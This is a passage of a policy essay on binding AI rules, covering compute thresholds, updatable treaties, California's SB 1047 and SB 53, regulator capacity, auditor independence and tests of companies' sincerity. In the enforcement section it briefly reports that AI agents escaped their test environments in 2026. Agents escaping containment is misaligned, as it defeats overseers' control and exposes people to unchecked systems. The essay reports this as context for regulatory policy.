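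The gap was in a draft, so the EU could close it without amending a law. If the EU had enacted the 2021 text quickly, the new law would have had no duties specific to the most capable models, though the EU might have fixed it faster than the ossification argument assumes. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, and the change took effect eight months later. But many companies wanted that delay, and an amendment that mainly tightened duties might have taken longer.

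The EU AI Act's prohibitions aged better than its categories of technology. The ban on social scoring applies whether the scoring software is a simple formula or a language model. But legislators can list only the uses they have thought of. The EU, for example, added its ban on AI-generated intimate imagery only in 2026.

### Compute thresholds

A *compute threshold* uses the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a stand-in for danger. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and California's current law on advanced models applies above 10^26. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, which avoids many of the problems with capability tests. But as training methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with fewer operations.

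Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, and the number needed falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, it takes 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* operations. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an efficiency doubling time of 16 months, which makes *r* about 1.7.

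| Annual fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At any of these rates, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would soon miss efficient models with the dangerous ability. The Reason Foundation points out that it would also still cover older, inefficient models, so the threshold can be both too narrow and too broad.

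Developers have other ways to get more ability from less training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a larger one, and extra computation while a model is answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. It quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". Training compute is also a poor measure of a model's safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that California's threshold would not cover what were then DeepSeek's latest models, although US government testers had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable American models.

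An early version of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, also covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to match the benchmark performance of those above the compute threshold. This would have included models that performed as well with less compute, but it relied on the sort of benchmark that OpenAI later found to be faulty. The final bill used only compute and cost.

Some supporters of binding limits accept much of this criticism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for thresholds above which developers would have to pause, but concedes that innovation would soon make any fixed number outdated. It proposes that regulators revise the number quickly and use capability tests to recalibrate it. Because binding rules can be updated this way, the evidence on efficiency is only a weak argument against them, though it is a strong one against fixed numbers.

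### When a definition caught the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members agreed to control products and technology connected with *intrusion software*, partly because companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that either extracts data or makes the device run outside instructions.

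Security researchers write code that does the same things. To show that a flaw is real, they often build a program that exploits it, then send the details to the manufacturer, which may be in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed regulations to implement the controls in 2015, researchers and companies warned that they might need export licences to report flaws. The same year, HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. The United States renegotiated the controls with the other members, and in December 2017 the members exempted technology that people share to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents.

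This is good evidence that a well-meant definition can burden the people it should protect, and that they may be right to oppose it. But the Arrangement is nonbinding. Its members agree on control lists by consensus, and each then applies them through its own laws. This allowed the United States to delay its own regulations, but the members still took four years to correct the shared definition. A nonbinding text can be as slow to change as a treaty if everyone must agree.

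### Binding rules with an updating procedure

An *adaptable binding rule* is an enforceable rule with a built-in way to change its details, such as a review date, a sunset clause or an annex that a regulator can update. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties change the controls as follows:

1. A party proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat sends it to all the others at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
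2. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
3. The UN, as depositary, notifies all parties of the decision. Six months later it binds every one of them, including those that voted against it, without fresh ratification.

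The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, by the end of the century. The parties later used adjustments to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and then by 1996. Adjustments apply only to chemicals the protocol already controls. To add hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, the parties needed an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

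The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It also lists particular chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors check, and it has a procedure for adding chemicals to them. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attack still involved a prohibited weapon, because the convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose.

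A member state can propose a change to the schedules, which the head of the treaty's organisation then evaluates. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after the organisation announces its approval. If a state objects, a conference of all members decides. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. The conference approved additions from both proposals in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, again without ratification.

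The convention combines a standard that hardly goes out of date with a list that members can update. An AI law could similarly forbid developers to supply AI for building weapons of mass destruction, whatever the size of the model, and specify in an annex which developers must run which tests. But taking twenty months to bring a proposed update into effect would be slow for AI. Even if the compute needed for a given ability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about sixfold in that time.

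The EU can update some parts of its AI Act faster than others. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the Act's compute thresholds by *delegated act*, a regulation it adopts under powers in the law. Parliament and the Council then have at least three months to object. The Commission can't change the list of prohibited practices this way, so new prohibitions still need full legislation.

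Legislatures can sometimes act quickly too. In 2024 California passed a law on labelling AI-generated content that applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this threshold on 30 September 2026, effective immediately.

### Distrust of the updater

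Someone who accepts that a law can adapt may still distrust whoever adapts it. A company may fear that an agency will keep lowering a threshold until the law covers ordinary products. Safety advocates may fear that it will raise the threshold under industry pressure. Guzman and Meyer's point about power also applies to formal procedures, since a state outvoted on an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol must still comply with it.

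In the United States, agencies' legal authority is also in dispute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court accepted that Congress may expressly authorise an agency to define a term, so Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2024), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, discuss another limit, the requirement that Congress give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts apply it leniently for now, but the Supreme Court may become stricter, so a statute with specific criteria for updates would be safer.

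Frequent updates also make the law harder to predict. A developer may plan a model while one threshold applies and release it after the threshold has changed. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving notice of changes and exempting models already in training. They can reduce distrust by limiting what the agency may change, or by reserving a veto for themselves. A Carnegie Endowment paper from 2025 expresses doubt that regulators could keep the criteria for model-based regulation up to date. It proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models, an approach US law takes in banking and insurance.

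A critic who sincerely objects to one body updating the definitions should be able to name another that would be acceptable, or suggest limits that would make the first acceptable. If no regulator or procedure would satisfy the critic, the real objection is to the competence or fairness of regulators and has little to do with definitions going out of date.

### Governor Newsom's two decisions

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that had divided AI companies. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty attacks and other critical harms, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire independent auditors. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "adaptability is critical". He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might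 prove as dangerous, and that it applied strict requirements even to basic functions of large systems. He wanted a law based on empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He did not reject binding rules in general, and said that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) included a procedure for updating its compute threshold. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state agency would have updated the compute figure by regulation, with the approval of a nine-member board. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, so Newsom's complaint about smaller models had some merit, but he could have asked for the agency to be given that power. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in his office's statement *Senator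 Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time for changes.

A year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares the two.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
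| Changes to the definition | Yearly agency regulation, with a board's approval | Yearly recommendations, which only the Legislature can adopt |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, shutdown capability, audits | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

If Newsom's main concern had been keeping the definition adaptable, SB 53 was a poor choice of bill to sign. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed that power, along with a requirement for independent audits, to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 doesn't deal with smaller models either, although legislators acknowledged in the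 California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) that such models might become dangerous and need further legislation. Newsom did not return to the subject in his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025). In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), his office listed the yearly recommendations among the law's features, under the heading "Responsiveness".

Newsom's other stated reasons fit his later conduct better. After the veto he convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on their recommendations. The law is also adaptable in a different way, because large developers write their own safety frameworks and must review them every year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as combining flexibility with independent accountability. Newsom also accepted a binding law with civil penalties, which someone opposed to every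 constraint on AI companies would not have done.

Newsom may have mainly wanted to avoid a fight with the technology industry, which would also explain why he vetoed the stricter bill and signed the milder one. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the industry's lobbying weakened SB 53. Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for helping to refine SB 53, but that doesn't show which changes it asked for. The two decisions are decent evidence that Newsom was willing to sign some binding law, but they do little to show that adaptability was the deciding factor.

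### Offering an adaptable binding rule

If an actor opposes a binding rule only because its definitions will age, it should accept the same rule with a workable way to update them. Legislators can test this by offering the rejected rule again with the same duties and penalties, changing only the updating procedure. SB 53 was a poor test of this because it changed all three, and Newsom may have signed it because of any of those changes.

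A sincere opponent might accept the offer, or ask for a different updater or a shorter review period. Raising a new objection instead would suggest that the original one was a pretext. Acceptance is weaker evidence of sincerity if the duties are light or the actor expects to control the updates. Proposing a workable procedure before anyone else does is better evidence. For example, the Center for Data Innovation criticises fixed thresholds but asks Congress to have a federal agency develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and to create a process for updating it.

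Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. Governor Newsom leaves office days later, so his successor will have to decide whether to sign any resulting bill. Companies that have called the 10^26 threshold crude will be able to propose a better one, even if it covers more of their own models.

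## Can regulators enforce binding AI rules?

A law with good tests and lasting definitions may still fail because nobody can enforce it. A regulator of advanced AI needs staff who understand how companies build models, access to those models and to internal records, computers to run tests, and money to defend its decisions in court against very rich companies. Few governments have all of these. OpenAI argued in 2024 that state rules would spread scarce talent even more thinly.

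Some people oppose binding rules because they doubt regulators can enforce them. They expect a weak regulator to pursue whichever cases it happens to notice. It may also depend on companies to explain and test their own models. Or it may do nothing, and companies that see one law go unenforced may take the next one less seriously.

The invented numbers from the red-lines pledge also show how a staff shortage can make a law ineffective. Suppose a law covers 30 companies, each of which would gain 10 units from a breach and be fined 30 if caught. As with the pledge, the chance of being caught must exceed one in three to deter cheating. A regulator that chose companies at random and never missed a breach would therefore have to investigate more than ten a year. If it has staff for only three, honest companies bear costs that most cheats avoid, so even a principled company has a reason to object.

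The legislature could instead raise the fine above 100, which would deter cheating with only three investigations a year. But the few companies that paid would have good reason to complain of arbitrary treatment and to fight the regulator in court, which would take up more of its staff's time. A better remedy is to rely on complaints and reports from employees, which can direct a small regulator to the most likely offenders, rather than choosing companies at random.

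The number of staff a regulator needs also depends on the rule. Only a few companies train the most powerful models, so regulating those models takes a small group of unusually skilled people. A regulator of AI in hiring or lending has to watch many more organisations, though it can often work from their records. The EU leaves most of this second kind of regulation to its member states. Sixteen of them missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, according to 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico report. Six of the sixteen, including Austria and Belgium, had still not chosen an authority, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions.

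### The EU, British and American bodies

The main public bodies that test advanced models in the EU, the UK and the United States have different powers and resources.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About 125 to 140 staff | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year |
| Legal powers over developers | Can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines | None | None |
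| Access to models | Legal right | By agreement | By agreement |

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the European Commission's AI Office as the only body that can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the powers listed in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

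The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. But *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October 2026 AFP report in The New Indian Express, puts the total at around 125.

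Many of these people do not enforce anything, since the office also promotes research and innovation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models had 71 people between them, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027. That would make 111. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

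The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a British government department and has more money than its American counterpart. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. But the institute relies on companies' permission to test their models. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned about AI that could improve itself, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

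In 2026 the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes it as tiny. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that politicians would alter or suppress its findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

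These figures support the claim that capacity is short, especially in the United States, but they don't show that skilled people refuse to work for governments. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had trouble filling senior posts. Still, the office recruited a safety researcher from Oxford, a specialist from Google and another from the British institute, and it later filled the vacancy for a chief scientific adviser. Congress and the president could fix most of the American centre's problems.

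### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

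The second set was a sensible use of a small staff, since checking for a published summary requires no model tests and the companies that had ignored informal talks were the most likely to need a formal letter. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. He described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

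The Commission became more forceful after AI agents escaped from their test environments that summer. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

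The office has requested information from companies, but this is only a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate a model itself and then demand changes. Regnier said that companies had already handed over information because of the law but declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge how useful it was. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has far too few staff for the risks. He also wants it to have political backing and operational independence, which more hiring would not provide.

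### Enforcement across borders

The EU's experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows that a regulator can have legal powers and still lack access. AFP reported that US export control orders made the EU wait months to test the model, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. More staff in Brussels would not have solved the problem, because the US government's orders caused the delay.

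A treaty makes enforcement harder still. Each state could enforce the treaty's prohibitions through its own regulator, but the other states would want to know whether it was doing so. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but no international inspectorate exists for AI.

Governments have only begun to discuss international oversight of AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. Britain wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027 that would include oversight by independent experts. But President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

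The capacity argument is therefore stronger against a treaty that needs verification than against a national law. But it becomes circular when a government uses the lack of inspectors as a reason to reject the agreement that would create them. States created the nuclear and chemical inspectorates by treaty, so the inspectors could not have existed first. A government can still reasonably refuse to accept a prohibition until inspectors can check its rivals.

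### Does capacity come before the law or after it?

Supporters of binding rules reply that governments seldom build a regulator until a law gives it something to do. Finance ministries don't like to pay for inspectors who have nothing to enforce, and few specialists want a job that may disappear. On this view, a government that puts off binding rules until its regulator can enforce them will wait indefinitely.

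American car safety is a good example. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which led to the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The Act required the first federal safety standards by 31 January 1967, less than five months later. A new agency could not have developed them from nothing in that time, so Congress told it to base them on existing standards, and the agency met the deadline. Today it crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards.

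The agency's inexperience also caused delays. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court delayed a rule on protecting passengers in crashes because the agency had not specified its test dummy precisely enough for different testers to get consistent results. In 1973 the agency adopted a more precise specification, based on a dummy that General Motors had developed. The agency gained the expertise it needed after the mandate, but this took years and required help from a company it regulated. An AI regulator may have less time to learn.

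The AI Office followed a similar course. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. Early in 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only about 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. The office has since grown considerably, though it may only just have reached its original target. The member states that failed to name an authority show that a legal mandate doesn't guarantee the capacity to enforce the rules.

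Britain's experience suggests that a government can build capacity before it passes a law. Voss put the staff of Britain's institute at over 150 when the EU had about 30 people implementing the Act, and Britain had no AI law for the institute to enforce. But capacity without a legal mandate depends on whoever is in office. The American centre also began without its own law, and it lost two directors within months. In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

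If a regulator can't yet enforce a binding rule, the legislature can still pass it, fund the regulator and set a later date for the first penalties. The EU, for example, set its rules on general-purpose models to apply a year before the AI Office could enforce them. A regulator's weak capacity is a good reason to delay enforcement in this way, but a poor reason to rely on companies' promises indefinitely.

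### Private auditors

If the state can't hire enough experts, it could require companies to hire private auditors. Illinois, with SB 315, and California, with its registry of AI auditors, are turning to private auditors. An auditing firm can pay higher salaries than a government, and the same specialists can examine several developers. The state then has to supervise a few auditors and can leave most of the technical work to them.

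But an auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to please that client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed the arrangement in three main ways:

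- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent other people to repeat some of the measurements.

Auditors working under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

AI companies have even more control over their evaluators than those plants had over their auditors. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a fuller version of the Associated Press report, points out that the companies can drop evaluators as well as limit their access. An audit law could prevent this by specifying who appoints the auditors and what they may see. A registry alone would not, since it can help the public check an auditor's credentials without changing who pays the auditor. The industry-funded body Google has proposed raises the same question of who controls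 the money.

Repeating the Gujarat reforms for AI would also take government staff to assign the auditors, run the central pool, recheck a sample of the audits and remove bad auditors. The staff who recheck audits would need considerable skill, because evaluating an AI model is much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions. Auditors can reduce the number of experts a government needs, but it still needs some of its own.

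### Who supports a stronger regulator?

A company that opposes binding rules because regulators are weak should want stronger regulators. It should support larger budgets and better salaries for technical staff, give the regulator access to its models, and agree to pay fees that help fund the regulator's work. American drug companies, for example, have paid fees towards government reviews of their products since 1992. If a company cites weak capacity while lobbying against all of these measures, its lobbying is evidence that weak capacity is not its real reason.

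OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing, as a company that sincerely prefers flexible rules would. But the request is only weak evidence of sincerity, because taxpayers would provide the money and the centre can't punish OpenAI. Stronger evidence would be support for a mandatory fee, or for a legal right for the centre to examine OpenAI's models and publish the results without the company's approval.

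Gifts from AI companies are also ambiguous. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British biosecurity laboratory £200 million in credits for using their models, according to TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and a laboratory that builds its work around them may come to depend on the donors. A fee set by law would give the regulator money that no company could withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

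A sincere company may still oppose a particular proposal, but it should be able to suggest an alternative. If it thinks a flat fee would ruin small developers, it could suggest a fee that rises with revenue. If it thinks the regulator couldn't protect the company's models from theft, it could let officials examine them on its own premises.

Governments have less excuse, because they control the budgets. If a member state that never named its AI authority later opposes new EU rules for lack of enforcement, it will be citing a shortage it helped create. The test also applies to states that support a prohibition in principle but resist a treaty because nobody could verify compliance. They could support the body that Finland and Norway have proposed, help fund it and let its staff visit domestic developers. The test doesn't apply to Trump's opposition to international rules, since he says openly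 that guardrails are unnecessary.

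## Which behaviours would separate principle from positioning?

If a company or government gives one clear reason for resisting binding rules, such as poor measurement, observers can check whether it helps to solve that problem. But many give several reasons at once, or none precise enough to test, so observers also need tests that don't depend on the stated reason.

Behaviour is evidence of motive only to the extent that it is more likely under one motive than the other. If legislators draft a bill so badly that every company would oppose it, a company's opposition is not evidence of either motive. Critics often ask only whether safety-washing would explain an actor's behaviour, and it usually would. They also need to ask how often a principled actor would have done the same.

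### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 companies have each promised to publish their safety tests and report serious incidents, and that 50 are safety-washers and 50 are principled. When a bill would write both promises into law, 40 of the safety-washers oppose it. So do 20 of the principled companies, perhaps because they distrust the bill's definitions. For an observer who knows only that a company opposed the bill, the chance that it is a safety-washer is 40 in 60, or 67%.

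The legislator then offers the opponents an adaptable version, with the same duties and penalties but with definitions that an agency can update every year. Of the 40 safety-washers, 28 (70%) reject this too, as do 2 (10%) of the 20 principled opponents. A company that rejects both versions therefore has a 93% chance (28 in 30) of being a safety-washer. Among the companies that accept the adaptable version, 12 (40%) are safety-washers and 18 are principled. That 40% is only a little below the original 50%, because these companies opposed the first bill and three in ten safety-washers accept the second.

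A safety-washer is twice as likely as a principled actor to oppose the first bill (0.8 ÷ 0.4), so opposition raises the odds of safety-washing from 1:1 to 2:1. A safety-washer is seven times as likely to reject the adaptable version (0.7 ÷ 0.1), so rejecting that too raises the odds to 14:1. A safety-washer is a third as likely to accept it (0.3 ÷ 0.9), so accepting it instead lowers the odds from 2:1 to 2:3.

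The result also depends on how suspicious the observer was to begin with.

| Initial probability of safety-washing | After the company opposes the first bill | If it also rejects the adaptable version | If it accepts the adaptable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 78% | 14% |
| 50% | 67% | 93% | 40% |
| 80% | 89% | 98% | 73% |

Two observers may disagree about the bill as well. One who thinks it badly drafted might expect 70% of principled companies to oppose it, and the company's opposition would then raise that observer's probability of safety-washing only from 50% to 53%. Observers who disagree about a company's motive are therefore often disagreeing partly about the quality of a bill.

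Tests can also overlap. The 10% figure has to be the share of principled companies that would reject the second bill after opposing the first, and those companies may share a reason for rejecting it, such as distrust of the agency that would update it. If 35% of them would reject it, a safety-washer is only twice as likely to do so, and the final probability of safety-washing is 80% instead of 93%. Overlap is greatest when one act repeats another. Suppose the company's trade association also testifies against the adaptable version, after asking the company's lobbyists what to say. The probability should stay at 93%, but an observer who treated the testimony as fresh evidence of the same strength would raise it to 99%.

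### Writing one's own promises into law

A company that already keeps a promise would have to change little to obey a law with the same content, and the law would bind its competitors too. A safety-washer would lose the chance to break the promise with little consequence. So principled companies should accept laws that codify their own promises more often than safety-washers do.

Bills rarely copy a company's promise exactly. A company may have promised to "assess risks", while the bill defines a proper assessment, lets courts decide whether the company's assessment was adequate, and allows private citizens to sue. An observer should list what the bill adds to the promise. If the company objects only to the additions and offers a text without them, its opposition is weak evidence of safety-washing. Opposition to what it had already promised is much stronger evidence.

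Sometimes an opponent doesn't identify which part it objects to. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Because the White House called the bill unfixable, Utah's legislators had no amendment to offer and couldn't find out which duty was the problem. But an executive order had already directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the administration may have objected to any state law on the subject.

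Support for codification can mislead too. A company may endorse a bill it expects to fail, weaken its promise before it becomes law, or want a strict law because smaller competitors would struggle to comply. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of advanced models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on how slowly political institutions respond to AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. Amodei's support for mandatory testing can't settle whether they are true, because a company seeking dominance might support it too. Observers could learn more from whether the company also supports exemptions or help for small developers.

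### Saying the same to everyone

A company that opposes binding rules on principle believes its reasons are good, so it should give them to the public as readily as to legislators. A safety-washing company benefits from praising safety in public while its lobbyists oppose a binding bill in private meetings and its trade association takes the blame for the opposition.

Comparing a company's statements for contradictions will miss some cases because, as Rosenstock points out, a company can mislead people without saying anything false. Listeners usually assume that a speaker's emphasis reflects the evidence, so a company that explains the reasons for doubt at length and barely mentions those for concern can make the evidence seem weaker than it is. If a company's safety policy describes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks over several pages, an observer can check how much the company says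 about that danger when it testifies to legislators.

A trade association's position is weaker evidence than a company's own, because the association speaks for many members. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A member that had publicly supported such laws might have argued against the CCIA's position and lost, but it could say so with little risk. If journalists ask whether it agrees with the association and it won't answer, its silence is stronger evidence than its membership.

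The easiest way for a company to fake consistency is to tell every audience that it supports something as vague as "sensible regulation". It can also have others make its case. Rosenstock warns that developers might "launder" their claims through academic or government channels, which make a commercial argument look disinterested. By contrast, CCIA put its own name on its estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Readers therefore know to check CCIA's assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI, on which the estimate depends.

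### The same flexibility for rivals

A company that believes binding rules work badly for a new technology should believe this about its competitors' products too. A safety-washer wants flexibility for convenience, so it may ask for voluntary commitments for itself but licences or bans that would restrict others. Such a difference can be justified, for example if a competitor's models have weaker safeguards or the competitor works closely with a hostile government. The company should then be able to state a general criterion, such as resistance to hijacking, and accept the same restriction if its own models fail to meet it. Supporting flexible rules for rivals is weak evidence of principle if those rivals are too small to threaten the company.

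Requests for federal preemption are harder to interpret. A company that asks Congress to override state AI laws may want one clear national standard, or it may want to remove the only binding rules that apply to it. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued for consistency at a debate in December 2026, saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, and said such conflicts are especially expensive for small businesses.

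A principled preference for flexibility also gives some reason to let states set their own rules, because legislators who don't yet know which rules work can learn from watching several states try different ones. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy" in the same debate. He opposed a proposal to override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) had described such a proposal in June. A three-year limit suits someone who wants to keep options open better than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. But three years without enforceable rules would also suit a safety-washer, so observers need to look at what Congress would replace the state laws with.

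The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, shows how a bill's wording can determine its effect on state AI laws. The original text would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

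Opposition to the floor is poor evidence of safety-washing, because under a floor companies could still face different laws in every state. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". A better test is to offer companies a federal law that adopts the strictest duties found in any state and overrides everything else. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center came close to proposing this at the December debate when he urged Congress to match the strongest state protections. Such a law would give companies the consistency they ask for without weakening the rules. A company that wants a single standard should accept it or explain which of the duties is unworkable, while one that wants fewer duties will reject it.

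### When a promise becomes expensive

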